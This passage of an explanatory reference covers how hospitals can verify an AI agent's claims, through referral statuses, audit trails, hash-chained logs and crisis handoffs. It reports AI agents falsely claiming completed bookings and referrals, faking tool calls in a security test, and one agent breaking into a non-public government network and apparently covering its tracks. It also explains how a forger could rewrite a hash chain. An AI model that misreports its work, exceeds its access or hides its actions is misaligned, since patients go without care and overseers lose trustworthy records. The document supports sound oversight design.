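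### The steps of a referral

In FHIR, the Task record tracks a piece of work. The ServiceRequest contains the ward's request, and a Task that points to it can show how far the recipient has got with it.

| Step | What the community team has done | Task status | What the patient could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | Nothing yet | requested | "We have sent your referral. The team has not picked it up yet." |
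| Received | Someone has taken it on and is considering it | received | "The team is considering your referral." |
| Accepted | The team has agreed to see the patient | accepted | "The team has agreed to see you. You don't have a date yet." |
| Scheduled | The team has booked a visit | accepted, with a local label such as "scheduled" | "Your appointment is on Tuesday 8 December at 10:00." |
| Attended | A nurse has seen the patient | in-progress, with a local label such as "attended" | "The team has recorded your visit on 8 December." |
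| Result returned | The team has sent its findings and plan back | completed | "The team has sent its plan to your family doctor." |

HL7 Australia's *AU eRequesting Implementation Guide* (2024) defines a task as "received" only once a possible recipient has claimed it and is deciding whether to do it, so arrival in an inbox is not enough. If the recipient declines, the status becomes "rejected", and the ward has to find the patient another service.

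Scheduling and attendance have no status of their own. Medplum's *Using Tasks to Manage Workflow*, a guide for software developers, recommends recording such stages in a second field, "businessStatus", where each organisation chooses its own labels. The ward and the clinic therefore have to agree on what the labels mean, and also on what "completed" means, since HL7 defines it only as "The task has been completed." A clinic might mark a task "completed" after booking the appointment, and the ward might then assume that a nurse had seen the patient.

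Some software skips the early statuses and marks every task "ready". HL7 intends this for work where acceptance can be assumed, such as tasks within one team. If the ward's software marked referrals to another organisation this way, staff couldn't tell from the status whether anyone there had agreed to help. The ward agent also shouldn't be able to change these statuses, or it could mark its own referral as accepted.

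If nobody opens the referral, the status stays at "requested" and no error appears, so the ward needs a deadline. The panel recommended that both sides agree on expected waiting times and a backup plan for stalled referrals. The patient can have a deadline too, such as "If you haven't heard from the team by noon on Thursday, ring the ward," but the panel warned against making patients solely responsible for following up.

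### Where referrals and results get lost

In *Closing the Referral Loop*, Patel, Schettini and colleagues (2018) analysed 103,737 attempts to schedule specialist visits in a large American health system over one year. Of every 100 attempts, about 39 had no appointment date, 26 had a date but no record of a completed visit, and 35 ended in a recorded visit. The figures come from the health record software, so unrecorded visits counted as incomplete. Even so, the largest loss came before anyone had set an appointment date.

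The last step, in which the specialist reports back, also often fails. *Improving the Effectiveness of Electronic Health Record-Based Referral Processes* cites studies in which specialists sent no feedback after 15 to 45% of referrals.

Psychiatric patients often miss their first outpatient appointment even when somebody has booked it. *Identifying risk factors and key strategies in linkage to outpatient psychiatric care* reports that about 65% of 229 inpatients did not attend theirs. Discussion of the discharge plan between ward staff and outpatient clinicians was one of three steps that more than tripled the odds of attendance, after the researchers adjusted for known risk factors.

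A booking seems to matter most to patients who have had no recent care. *The Effectiveness of Discharge Planning for Psychiatric Inpatients* (Smith, Haselden and colleagues, 2022) examined 18,793 discharges in New York State. Among patients with no outpatient psychiatric visits in the previous six months, those with a booking were about three times as likely to attend within a week as those without one. Yet 28% of this group left hospital without a booking, compared with 15.1% of patients who had been in regular care. Some may have refused a booking and been less likely to attend anyway, so the booking itself probably explains only part of the difference in attendance.

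Patients referred from emergency care also often miss their first appointment. *Care Pathways and Initial Engagement in Early Psychosis Intervention Services* followed 999 referrals to a Canadian programme for young people with early psychosis. Overall, 22.9% did not attend the first consultation, compared with 33.2% of those referred from an emergency department or a bridging clinic. *Virtual Delivery of Early Psychosis Care* reports that attendance rose from 77.1% to 84.1% after the programme began offering virtual care. The average wait also fell from 18.3 to 12.6 days, so virtual care may not be the main reason attendance rose.

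Estimates of how often test results get inadequate follow-up vary even more. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* cites one study in which follow-up was inadequate for 6.8% of alerts about abnormal results and another in which it was inadequate for 62% of abnormal glucose tests. The studies differed in setting and in how they defined follow-up.

### An alert to the wrong person

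An alert can be delivered, but not to the person who needs it. A hospital for American veterans tested patients for hidden blood in their stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. Its software was supposed to alert the patient's primary care practitioner to every positive result. In *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) interviewed staff, tracked 490 alerts, and found that about a third of the results had not been reaching that practitioner.

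Patients often returned the test kit with no order in the computer, and laboratory staff couldn't tell who had requested the test. As a workaround, staff entered a laboratory employee as the person who had ordered it, expecting the software to alert the practitioner too. Because of a wrong setting, it alerted only the laboratory employee.

The researchers found no follow-up within 30 days for 29.9% of these misdirected alerts, compared with 4.5% of the others. After staff corrected the setting, that share fell to 5.4% and stayed low for the four months the researchers tracked. They found no delayed cancer diagnosis among the patients. They couldn't determine when or how the setting came to be wrong.

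All of these cases would have passed a check that only confirmed the software had delivered an alert. To catch the fault, the check would have had to compare the recipient with the person responsible for the patient. An agent's report that "I have told the on-call nurse" needs the same check against the current rota, since the message may have gone to last week's nurse.

Sending the alert to more people isn't a safe remedy. In the veterans' hospital study of abnormal scans described earlier, timely follow-up was less likely when more than one clinician received the alert, and more likely when a radiologist also spoke to someone by phone or in person (Medical Xpress, 2009). Each recipient may have assumed that the other would act. Radiologists may also have phoned about the scans that worried them most, which could partly explain the better follow-up in those cases.

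### Results of closed-loop programmes

Programmes that track patients until follow-up takes place often report large gains. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up*, a systematic review on lung nodules (small spots on a scan that can be early cancer), found follow-up rates of up to 90% with tracking systems, compared with 21 to 65% in the comparison groups. Some studies counted follow-up as complete when it met clinical guidelines, and others when the tracking system recorded it as complete, so the 90% figure may overstate how well the systems work.

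*Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms* describes a radiology department that tracked abnormal results itself. It wrote to patients, arranged their tests, and asked the referring clinician for help if it couldn't reach a patient. Only 1% of the women had no follow-up. In another study, radiologists reminded doctors about overdue patients, and the share of women who missed their six-month check fell from 71.6% to 32.5%.

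A phone call before the first visit can help families follow through on a referral. *Improving Referral Adherence in a Developmental/Behavioral Clinic* reports that referral completion for children under five rose from 45% to about 75% after staff began calling their families. An AI agent could make such calls, but the clinic's result came from human callers and may not carry over.

*Enhancing Adherence to British Thoracic Society Guidelines for Follow-Up Chest Radiographs* describes a pneumonia project that included alerts a clinician had to acknowledge. The share of patients who had their follow-up X-ray rose from 16 of 50 to 35 of 50. The hospital introduced a structured pathway and began contacting patients at the same time as the alerts, so these figures don't show how much the acknowledgements contributed.

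The evidence from psychiatry is more modest. In Edmonton, Canada, a group of community psychiatrists agreed in advance to see newly discharged patients in any free hour they had, so patients no longer waited to be accepted. *Improving community care for patients discharged from hospital through zone-wide implementation* (Boora, Surood and colleagues, 2021) compared the year before the policy with the year after. The share of discharged patients seen within 30 days rose from 43.5% to 50.1%. For patients new to the service, the average wait for a therapist fell from 12.7 to 7.8 days.

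Meanwhile, the average wait for a first therapist assessment grew from 28 to 38 days for all referrals to the adult community programme. Boora and colleagues think a rise in the number of patients most likely caused this, but they couldn't rule out that discharged patients had displaced others. Tracking can show that a patient is still waiting, but it doesn't make more appointments available.

Nearly all of these are before-and-after comparisons in one place, where several things changed at once. Some projects also measure whether referrals were sent rather than whether they were received. *Improving Referral and Continuity of Care Through Structured Outpatient Disposition Planning* reports that documented referrals rose from about one a week to 853 under a new "closed-loop" pathway. This figure counts referrals sent, so an agent that issued referrals nobody read would raise it too.

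At a Florida hospital, staff faxed 210 psychiatric discharge summaries in under seven weeks, nearly all to one clinic. Joseph, Zalkin and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, then surveyed the clinic's staff and got five replies. All five said having the summary before the visit improved care, but only two were satisfied with how soon it came, and four found too little detail about medication changes. With so few replies, the survey is mainly useful as an example of complaints that the hospital could not have found in a log of 210 successful faxes.

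### Scanning the patient and the medicine

Some recipients can't reply, such as a sleepy patient being given a tablet. Many hospitals use barcodes to collect evidence at that moment. The nurse scans the patient's barcode and the medicine's, and the system checks that both are correct before the nurse gives the dose.

According to *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, earlier studies found fewer and less severe medication errors with barcode scanning. One British study also found that staff checked the identity of far more patients. Unlike a tick on a chart, a scan can prevent a mistake because it alerts the nurse to a mismatch before the patient gets the tablet.

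The scan shows only that a scanner read two barcodes. Nurses sometimes put a patient's barcode on an object that is easier to reach, and can then scan it without going near the patient. Even a scan done properly can't show that the patient swallowed the tablet. An agent that drafts the record should keep the scan separate from the nurse's statement that she gave the dose, as with data from a bedroom sensor.

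Staff work around barcode systems to save effort, but also because scanning is sometimes difficult or impossible. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interviews and similar studies, lists missing or faulty barcodes on medicines and wristbands, poor network connections, interruptions, and software that doesn't fit the way nurses work. In *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017) set out a study in four Dutch hospitals to measure whether workarounds lead to errors, and warned that hospitals often don't use such systems as intended. A hospital that wants trustworthy scans therefore has to repair wristbands and scanners quickly, and let nurses honestly record when a barcode is unreadable.

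### Recording a visit to someone's home

A home care worker usually works without colleagues, so a false claim of a visit is hard to detect. In 2016, Congress required states to introduce electronic visit verification for Medicaid home care. The worker typically logs in and out on a phone or another device. According to the software vendor DCI, the system has to record the type of service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the location, and the start and end times.

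The reason was fraud. MACPAC's *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019) reports that 12% of the fraud cases state Medicaid units investigated in the 2015 financial year involved personal care, which is help with tasks such as washing and dressing. Indictments of personal care providers and attendants had risen by 56% in three years, and convictions by 33%.

Those figures describe the problem before the requirement, and it is much less clear what the systems have caught since. In June 2024, the federal health department's inspector general announced a review of whether states' visit data are complete and how states use them to fight fraud. As of July 2026, the project page, HHS OIG's *Use of Electronic Visit Verification Data for Medicaid Personal Care Services* (2024), still listed no report.

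OnLabor, a blog on labour law, calls the time and location tracking in electronic visit verification "rigid and invasive". It argues that the tracking casts suspicion on a low-paid workforce with many immigrant women and women of colour, and on their clients, who already face stigma for poverty and disability. The recorded location is usually the client's home, so tracking the worker also tracks the client. *CMS Implementation of Electronic Visit Verification is Imposing an Unfunded Mandate* (2018), from ANCOR, an association of disability service providers, objected that the cost would come out of services for disabled people.

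The blogger Carr points out that the law on electronic visit verification (EVV) requires systems to record a visit's location but doesn't mention satellite tracking, face recognition or voice recognition. He blames federal guidance and industry lobbying for the spread of these technologies. When a draft bill would have banned location tracking and biometrics in EVV systems, the National Association of Medicaid Directors asked lawmakers to drop the ban, as it explains in *State Associations Request Removal of EVV GPS Ban*.

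If a home care agency's AI agent tells a daughter "your mother's carer came at nine", the agency could check the visit log. The log would show that someone recorded a visit at that address, but not whether the carer helped her mother wash. Asking the mother would often give better evidence and be less intrusive, provided she remembers the morning and feels free to complain.

### How crisis lines hand people over

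A person in a suicidal crisis can't wait for a weekly report on unanswered referrals. Crisis lines therefore use warm transfers, sometimes called attended transfers, in which the first responder stays with the caller until the second has taken over. In a cold or blind transfer, the first responder forwards the call and hangs up.

In the United States, 988 connects callers to a network of more than 200 local crisis centres, and 911 connects them to emergency dispatchers. NENA (2025), the association that writes standards for 911 centres, strongly recommends against blind transfers between the two. When a caller is in immediate danger, the 988 counsellor generally keeps talking with them while a supervisor or colleague contacts the dispatcher. If the 988 centre can't transfer a text or chat conversation, it must contact the dispatch centre, which must confirm that it has received the information.

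The NENA standard also lists what the 988 centre should pass on. The list includes any known part of the address, the caller's number, a number for calling the centre back, the counsellor's name or ID, the specific reasons for thinking the danger is immediate, and whether the person agrees to the contact. Centres should also agree on what to do if a transfer fails.

Practice is less uniform than the standard. In California, Cal OES's *9-1-1/9-8-8 Transfer Recommendations* has the dispatcher tell callers about the transfer and ask them to stay on the line. A Cal OES draft from November 2025 adds that dispatchers should tell callers they can contact 988 directly if the call drops, but it calls for a warm handoff only "when possible".

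### A handoff that software can verify

A mental-health service could use the same pattern for its agent's handoff. In the example below, Maria is the nurse on duty and Tom is her backup. The time limits are illustrative and don't come from any standard, so a service would have to set its own and test them when it has the fewest staff on duty.

| Stage | Condition | Illustrative time since the request | What the person reads |
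|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The software has alerted Maria | 0 minutes | "I'm an AI program. I've asked Maria, our nurse on duty, to join this chat. She hasn't answered yet. You can call or text 988 at any time." |
| No answer | Maria hasn't responded, and the software alerts Tom | 1 minute | "Maria hasn't answered yet. I've also asked Tom, another nurse. I'm still in this chat." |
| Acknowledgement | Maria has opened the chat under her own login and accepted the case | By 2 minutes | "Maria has answered and is reading your messages." |
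| Takeover | Maria has written to the person, who has replied | By 4 minutes | "Maria is with you now. I'll stop replying." |
| Fallback | Nobody has taken over | 4 minutes | "Nobody from our team has joined. Please call 988 now, or 911 if you are in immediate danger." |

As with bookings, software should send these messages from fixed templates, and send each one only when its condition is met. The agent should ask for the person's agreement before making the request, as NENA requires of dispatchers who transfer a caller to 988. The 988 number comes first because it works even if everything after it fails. When ChatGPT falsely promised users a human, it didn't name the person or say when the user should stop waiting.

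If the agent says "I'm still in this chat," that also has to be true, so the software needs a timer that sends updates and raises the alarm even if the person stops replying. The agent should also keep talking with the person during the wait, within any limits clinicians have set.

Once Maria accepts, she is responsible, but the agent stays until the person has replied to her. If the person doesn't reply, she has to decide whether to phone. To decide, she needs the same information a 988 centre gives a dispatcher, including the person's own words, because an agent's summary can be wrong.

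When the fallback message goes out, the software should also phone an on-call manager rather than send emergency services automatically. Under the NENA standard, 988 centres must use the least invasive help available, and turn to 911 when an attempt is under way or when danger is imminent and they can't agree a less invasive plan with the person. A human should make that judgement, since an unwanted police visit can frighten someone who only needed to talk.

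A service with no staff at night shouldn't offer this handoff then. Its agent can say "Nobody from our team is available until 8 a.m." and help the person call a crisis line. Even during the day, some people will leave the chat when they hear that a nurse is coming, perhaps because they chose software to avoid talking to anyone. The service should count those departures along with the unanswered requests.

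Someone also has to review the agent's handoffs afterwards. The 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires a supervisor to review every request for emergency dispatch, ideally within 72 hours and with the counsellor who took the call. A service could do the same for its agent's handoffs.

### The work of acknowledging

Every acknowledgement takes somebody's time. A community team with 40 new referrals a week would have to open, accept, schedule and close each one in the software, on top of seeing the patients. The expert panel on referrals adopted the principle that a new process should add no administrative burden overall, and warned that administrative work contributes to burnout.

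Too many requests for acknowledgment also make each acknowledgment less informative. *Understanding missed opportunities for more timely diagnosis of cancer in symptomatic patients* lists alert fatigue and confusion over who is in charge of a patient as possible reasons doctors fail to act on abnormal results. In the veterans' study of scans, acknowledged alerts lacked timely follow-up almost as often as unacknowledged ones. A clinician who is used to clicking "OK" on dozens of alerts a day can acknowledge one without reading it.

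An acknowledgement is better if the recipient can't easily give it without doing some of the work. The community team could answer a referral with an appointment date or a reason for refusing, and the software could treat either as the acknowledgement. For a crisis handoff, Maria's first message to the person serves the same purpose.

Software can also check the status of every referral each morning and alert a named person only about the overdue ones. In the review on lung nodules, tracking systems with automatic alerts for missed follow-up roughly doubled completion on average (a relative benefit of 2.18, compared with 1.52 for tracking systems without alerts). The review did not adjust these averages for other differences between the studies.

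An acknowledgement from another AI agent does not show that a person has seen the referral, though services will be tempted to rely on one. If the community team's agent marks each referral "accepted" on arrival, the ward gets its answer within seconds and the patient reads that the team has agreed to help, although no nurse has seen the patient's name. The status should therefore include who or what set it, and the message to the patient should say "the team's software has received your referral" until a person on the team has accepted it.

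## What audit trails record and what they cannot prove

An investigator can find out who or what marked a referral "accepted" by checking the audit trail, a time-stamped log of who or what viewed or changed a record. Hospitals already use these logs to catch staff who open records without good reason. They can also use the logs to check an AI agent's claims, as long as the agent appears under its own name and can't edit the log.

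### A log entry, field by field

FHIR's record type for log entries is called AuditEvent. Suppose that on Friday 4 December the ward agent saves a draft referral for patient 4711. With the fields listed in HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, the ward's server might store this invented entry:

| Field | Invented entry | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| code, action | Create | The type of event |
| occurred | 4 December 2026, 14:02:11 | When the event took place |
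| recorded | 4 December 2026, 14:02:12 | When the server logged it |
| outcome | Success | Whether the action worked |
| agent | Ward discharge agent (software) | Who or what took part |
| patient | Patient/4711 | Whose data it was |
| entity | ServiceRequest/8802, version 1 | The record involved |
| authorization | Treatment | The permitted purpose |
| basedOn | Task/551, a nurse's request | The work that led to the event |
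| source | Ward EHR server | The system reporting the event |

In FHIR, an "agent" is any participant in an event, human or not, so the server could list the nurse there too.

Every field in this entry is correct, yet nobody has sent the referral. "Success" means only that the server saved version 1, and an investigator would have to open that version to see that it is a draft.

Many real audit entries may lack the details needed to check an agent's claim. HL7 requires only the type of event, the time of recording, at least one participant and the source, so a valid entry can omit the patient, the record and whether the action succeeded. A hospital that wants to check its agents' claims has to require those fields in its own software.

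HL7 also expects several log entries for one action, because every application involved should record it. Comparing these entries can show where an action may have failed. For example, if the agent's runtime logged a booking request but the clinic's server logged nothing, the request may never have arrived.

A separate FHIR record type, Provenance, describes where information came from. A Provenance record for the referral might list the ward agent as the drafter, the discharge letter as the source and a named doctor as the approver. According to HL7, the application that starts a change prepares the Provenance record, while the application that responds to the request often creates the AuditEvent. The agent's own system would therefore usually produce the Provenance record for its referral, so that record also needs to be checked.

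### What American rules require

HIPAA is the main American law on the privacy and security of health information. Its Security Rule requires hospitals and their contractors to have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health information, according to the *January 2017 cyber newsletter* (2017) from HHS, the federal health department. The word "examine" suggests that they must review these records as well as keep them.

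The HIPAA audit controls rule doesn't specify which events to log or what to retain, according to the compliance website D3Rx's *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))*. One hospital might therefore store every tool call its agents make, while another stores little more than logins. However, the official commentary in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations* does list unique user identification as a requirement.

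HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025. The final version is no longer on the department's regulatory agenda and will not be issued before July 2027, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), a post by the EHR Association, the trade group of EHR suppliers. Until then, the existing rule applies.

The federal office ONC also runs a voluntary certification programme for EHR software, which almost lost its audit-trail requirements. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, including "Auditable events and tamper-resistance" and "Audit report(s)" (ONC, *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria and keeps the privacy and security requirements.

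Most commenters had opposed the removal. Healthcare providers feared that developers would drop the functions to save money and that hospitals would have to check for themselves whether the software still had them. Small and rural providers worried most because they have the least power to get such features into a contract, according to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes the requirement that certified software show clinicians how its predictive AI tools were trained and validated. Hospitals will have to ask suppliers for that information. The office also says it wants future requirements for FHIR connections to "move beyond read-only interactions", which may let more agents change records.

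### Opening a record is not seeing a patient

An audit trail can show that an account opened or changed a record, but not that anyone saw the patient. For the emergency department notes that Berdahl and colleagues studied, the audit trail would presumably have shown the right doctor, patient and time of saving. It would not have shown that most of the documented questions were missing from the recordings. Even a click meant to show attention is weak evidence of it, as the veterans' study of scan alerts found.

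Logs are better at exposing late or altered entries. Winbourne Charles's observation record contained three entries from after his death, which were clearly false even without CCTV. In Henok Gebrsslasie's case, a healthcare assistant rewrote the observation sheet after missing her checks. Software that keeps old versions would let an investigator compare the two sheets and see when each was saved and under whose login.

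A late entry isn't always false. If a nurse records a 3 a.m. check at 6.50 a.m., she may have invented it, or she may have made the check and then spent three hours on an emergency. East London ward staff told Carthey that they sometimes filled in sheets from memory after doing the checks. An investigator who sees such a gap has reason to ask about it, but needs other evidence to establish whether the check took place.

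Timestamps will be less help in spotting false entries by AI agents. A worker who fills in a whole night's checks at dawn leaves a cluster of entries at 6.50, but an agent can write "checked, asleep" at exactly 3.00 every night without a sensor reading to support it. An investigator should therefore look for the reading in the sensor's own log.

### Who acted, when software acted

Many programs log in through a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. To save work, a hospital may let several programs share one. Suppose a patient's appointment is canceled and the log shows only "integration-service, update, success". The scheduling agent, the reminder program, or a receptionist using a screen that connects through the same account may have canceled it. Nobody can tell which from the log, and the hospital can't block one of them without cutting off the others.

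Letting an agent use a clinician's login is worse, because the log then records the agent's actions as the clinician's. Hospitals may not know how often this happens. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% said their organisations had AI agents in regular use. In the same survey, 72% of health industry leaders said that AI tools or agents were being adopted without the IT department's formal approval. The survey was for Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the problem. Still, an employee who sets up an unapproved agent may well run it under their own login, and its actions would look like theirs.

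Each agent needs its own identity, and the log should also name the person it acted for. FHIR allows this, because one entry can list several participants and mark which one initiated the event. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, suggests also giving an agent credentials that work only for one task and a limited time. These would also make it easier to match each log entry to its task.

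### What to keep for each claim

An ordinary audit entry doesn't contain what the agent told the patient. An investigator needs six more items to work out how a false report arose.

| Item | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The instruction | The clinic may have caused the false report, for example by telling the agent to assure every caller that a nurse has read their message |
| The tool call | It shows whether the agent asked for the right patient, service and date |
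| The raw response | It shows whether the software declared an error or replied "success" to something it had not done |
| The message to the patient | The delivered words may differ from the agent's draft |
| The approving human | A doctor may have read this request, or only approved a protocol that covers hundreds |
| The model version | False reports may have begun after an update |

The patient's record may change after the agent acts, so a reviewer needs to know what it contained at the time. ClinGuard, the checking system from Wu and colleagues at Duke, stores a hash of the information available before the agent proposes an action. It also records the versions of the rules and of the program that applied them, so an auditor can tell exactly which checker approved or blocked an action.

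The clinic then has to link each completion claim to the log. For the draft referral, the link might look like this:

```
claim:         "I have referred you to the community team"
log entry:     AuditEvent/7731, written by the ward's server
record:        ServiceRequest/8802, version 1
query result:  "draft", at 14:02:15
claim status:  pending
```

The linked entry must come from the system that did the work and, as with signed receipts, must record the kind of action the agent claimed. Software can flag a mismatch, such as a claimed booking linked to a "read" entry, without interpreting the conversation.

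Staff can also start from the server's log and check it against the agent's messages. If the log has two "create" entries for one patient but the agent reported only one booking, that would point to a duplicate the agent never mentioned.

For both searches, each tool call should carry a reference number that both the runtime and the server log. Their clocks also have to agree, because the order of events can matter as much as the events themselves. In the simulated case where GPT-5.6 Terra operated before reading the biopsy, the false report was detectable from the log only because the log had the events in the right order.

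### Why the agent must not keep the log

If an agent writes its own log, the log only repeats the agent's claim. An agent that mistakenly believes it made a booking would record one, and a deceptive agent could invent a whole call, as the agents in OpenAI's security test did when they faked tool calls. Agents may also try to hide real actions. Bettelheim cites a Cloud Security Alliance report that an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia broke into non-public parts of a government network in 2026 and appeared to try to cover its tracks.

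The runtime and the servers should therefore write the entries, under accounts the agent can't use. In ClinGuard's design, the agent can only propose an action. Separate software checks the proposal, carries it out and writes the log, and the agent never holds the keys that sign the entries. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on the same machine might get around this, so the log should also be kept on a different machine.

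HL7 says that servers generally shouldn't accept requests to change or delete an AuditEvent. This prevents an agent from altering the record through the normal FHIR connection, but a database administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's password, can still edit the stored data directly.

### Hash chaining in three entries

A hash chain makes such edits easier to detect. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the software calculates the new entry's hash from both its content and that earlier hash:

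- h₁ = H(entry 1)
- h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
- h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

H is the hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any text into a short code. Real hashes are much longer than the invented ones below.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, agent asks the server to send the referral | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | 14:03, server refuses | 3f9a | b21c |
| 3 | 14:04, patient receives "I have referred you" | b21c | 70e5 |

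If someone later changes "server refuses" to "server accepts" to hide the false report, entry 2 will produce a different hash, say d846, which won't match the b21c stored in entry 3. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

A careful forger would replace b21c with d846 in entry 3 and recalculate that entry's hash, which might become 19fb. All three entries would then match again. Only someone who had kept the old final hash, 70e5, could tell that the log had changed. Deleting entry 3 is even simpler, because entries 1 and 2 still match without any recalculation.

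Wu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and describe their log as tamper-evident rather than impossible to change. They call for the hospital to publish the latest hash regularly to an outside witness, use storage that allows each entry to be written only once, and give an oversight body a read-only copy. Frequent publication matters because if the witness receives a hash only at midnight, someone could rewrite that day's entries at 11 p.m. without the published hashes revealing the change.

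Maintaining and checking the chain takes little computing time. On one workstation, checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 656 milliseconds, and adding an entry took less than 0.05 milliseconds, regardless of the chain's length. Wu and colleagues see no need within a single hospital for a blockchain, in which many computers have to agree on each entry. They think such shared control becomes relevant between organisations with no common administrator, such as a hospital and an insurer.

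Hash chaining protects an entry from later changes, but it doesn't make the entry true. If the runtime records "safety plan reviewed" only because the agent said so, and no review took place, the chain will preserve the false statement.

### The privacy of therapy conversations

A complete log of an agent's work could include everything a patient tells it, such as an affair, drug use or thoughts of suicide. Patients who know this may hold back what a therapist needs to hear. The log could also expose these disclosures to the wrong people, because HL7 intends AuditEvents for security, privacy and records staff, most of whom have no part in the patient's care.

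Transcripts can also reach people who were never meant to see them. Bettelheim recounts a 2024 case in which an AI meeting assistant from the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

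For bookings and referrals, a clinic can avoid most of the problem by logging only the tool call, the server's reply and the sentence in which the agent reported the result. These are enough to check a claim such as "I have booked you for Tuesday at 10," so the log can leave out the patient's reasons for wanting the appointment. Even this shorter log is sensitive, because an entry about a referral to a community mental health team reveals that someone is receiving psychiatric care.

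The same approach fails when an agent claims to have counselled a patient, since the conversation is the only evidence that the agent went through the safety plan. The clinic can instead keep the transcript in a separate store that only the treating team and an authorised investigator can open. The audit trail would contain the transcript's hash and a reference to it, and the server would log each time someone opened the transcript. A reviewer could then confirm that nobody had altered the transcript, and security staff could do their daily work without reading it.

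Separate storage also lets the clinic delete a transcript without breaking the hash chain, because the chain contains only the transcript's hash. If the chain contained the patient's words themselves, removing them would break it. The software should add a secret random value to the transcript before calculating the hash, because otherwise someone could guess a short message such as "yes" and check the guess against the hash. The clinic should delete that value along with the transcript.

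Choosing when to delete transcripts is harder, because early deletion limits what a thief or a curious employee can find but can also destroy the patient's evidence. Zane Shamblin's family and Allan Brooks could show what ChatGPT had promised because the conversations still existed. A service could offer patients a copy and keep its transcript until the period for complaints has passed, or longer if someone has reported harm. The service should follow fixed rules about what it deletes and when, and the agent shouldn't be able to choose which parts of its own conversations are kept.

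## How much to check, and who should check it

Once a clinic has a program that queries the appointment book, it can check every booking the agent reports with almost no extra effort. Staff time is scarcer. A nurse who phones the community team about every referral has fewer hours for patients, so a service has to decide which claims a person should check, which a program can check alone, and which need only be sampled.

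### Ranking actions by what a false report would do

The ranking depends on how badly a false report could hurt the patient, how soon somebody would notice, and whether anyone could still put things right. How often the agent makes false reports matters too, but a clinic seldom knows that at the start.

The time it takes to discover an error is easy to overlook. In August 2026 the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, published a discussion paper on generative AI. Its framework rates software by how independently it acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output, according to the law firm Covington (2026). It has no separate scale for how long an error stays hidden. Booking an appointment with a community team and sending a referral to the same team might well get the same rating. Yet if the agent falsely claims to have done either, the missing booking will be discovered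 by the time of the appointment, while the missing referral may never be noticed.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, sort clinical AI by how much authority it has. They define five levels, from A0 (information only) to A4 (adaptive autonomous management), and assign a level to each task and action in the workflow rather than to a whole product. At A2, a human authorises each case before the software acts. At A3, the software acts within set limits without that approval. The levels describe who gives permission, but permission doesn't show that an action worked, so a referral approved by a doctor needs the same check afterwards as one the agent sent alone.

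The table below is this reference's own synthesis. No regulator or professional body has endorsed it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Task | Harm if falsely reported | When it would come to light | Can anyone repair it? | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A missed visit | At the time of the visit | Usually, by rebooking | Automatic delivery receipt, plus a regular sample that staff check |
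| Appointment | A lost visit | When the patient arrives | Usually, after a delay | Query of the appointment book before the patient reads the message, and again before the reminder |
| Referral | Nobody takes the patient on | Possibly never | Only after weeks without care | Query for an active referral, then acceptance by the team before a deadline, with a named person chasing late ones |
| Medication order | A missed or doubled dose | Hours to weeks | Not always | Clinician's authorisation, query for exactly one active order, and confirmation from the pharmacy |
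| Welfare check | A person in danger is left alone | At the next real contact | Perhaps not | Evidence for every check that the agent didn't write, and a blank entry until it exists |
| Crisis handoff | A person waits for help that isn't coming | Minutes, or never | Perhaps not | A named human accepts and writes to the person, with a timer, a fallback and a later review of every case |

A service should go by the worst of the three answers, not their average. A false crisis handoff may be discovered within minutes, but early discovery doesn't help if the harm is irreversible. The patient's situation can also move a task down the table. A service should check an appointment for someone who left a psychiatric ward yesterday as carefully as a referral, and phone the clinic if its server doesn't respond to the query.

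### How many false claims get through

The customer-service runs in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* allow a rough calculation. They include 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones. If the agent also claimed success in every run that really succeeded, the false share of all success claims was:

616 / (616 + 8,146) = 616 / 8,762 ≈ 7%

At that rate, about 70 of every 1,000 claims would be false.

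| Share of false claims the check catches | False claims left, per 1,000 | False share of the claims that patients read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 7% |
| 50% | 35 | 3.6% |
| 90% | 7 | 0.7% |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.08% |

Even with the 99% check, a service that sends 1,000 such messages a week would send a false one about every ten days. The table also assumes that the check never flags a true claim. If it wrongly flagged 4% of true claims, staff would have to look into an extra 37 valid bookings per 1,000 messages.

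A clinic has to audit its own agent because it can't adopt the 7% as its rate. The customers were simulated, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The figure also depends on the mix of tasks, since 11.7% of success claims were false in the airline and retail tasks but only 0.4% were in telecom. It excludes the 361 failed runs with ambiguous closing messages, and would rise to 10.7% if all of them were false successes.

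### What a clean sample proves

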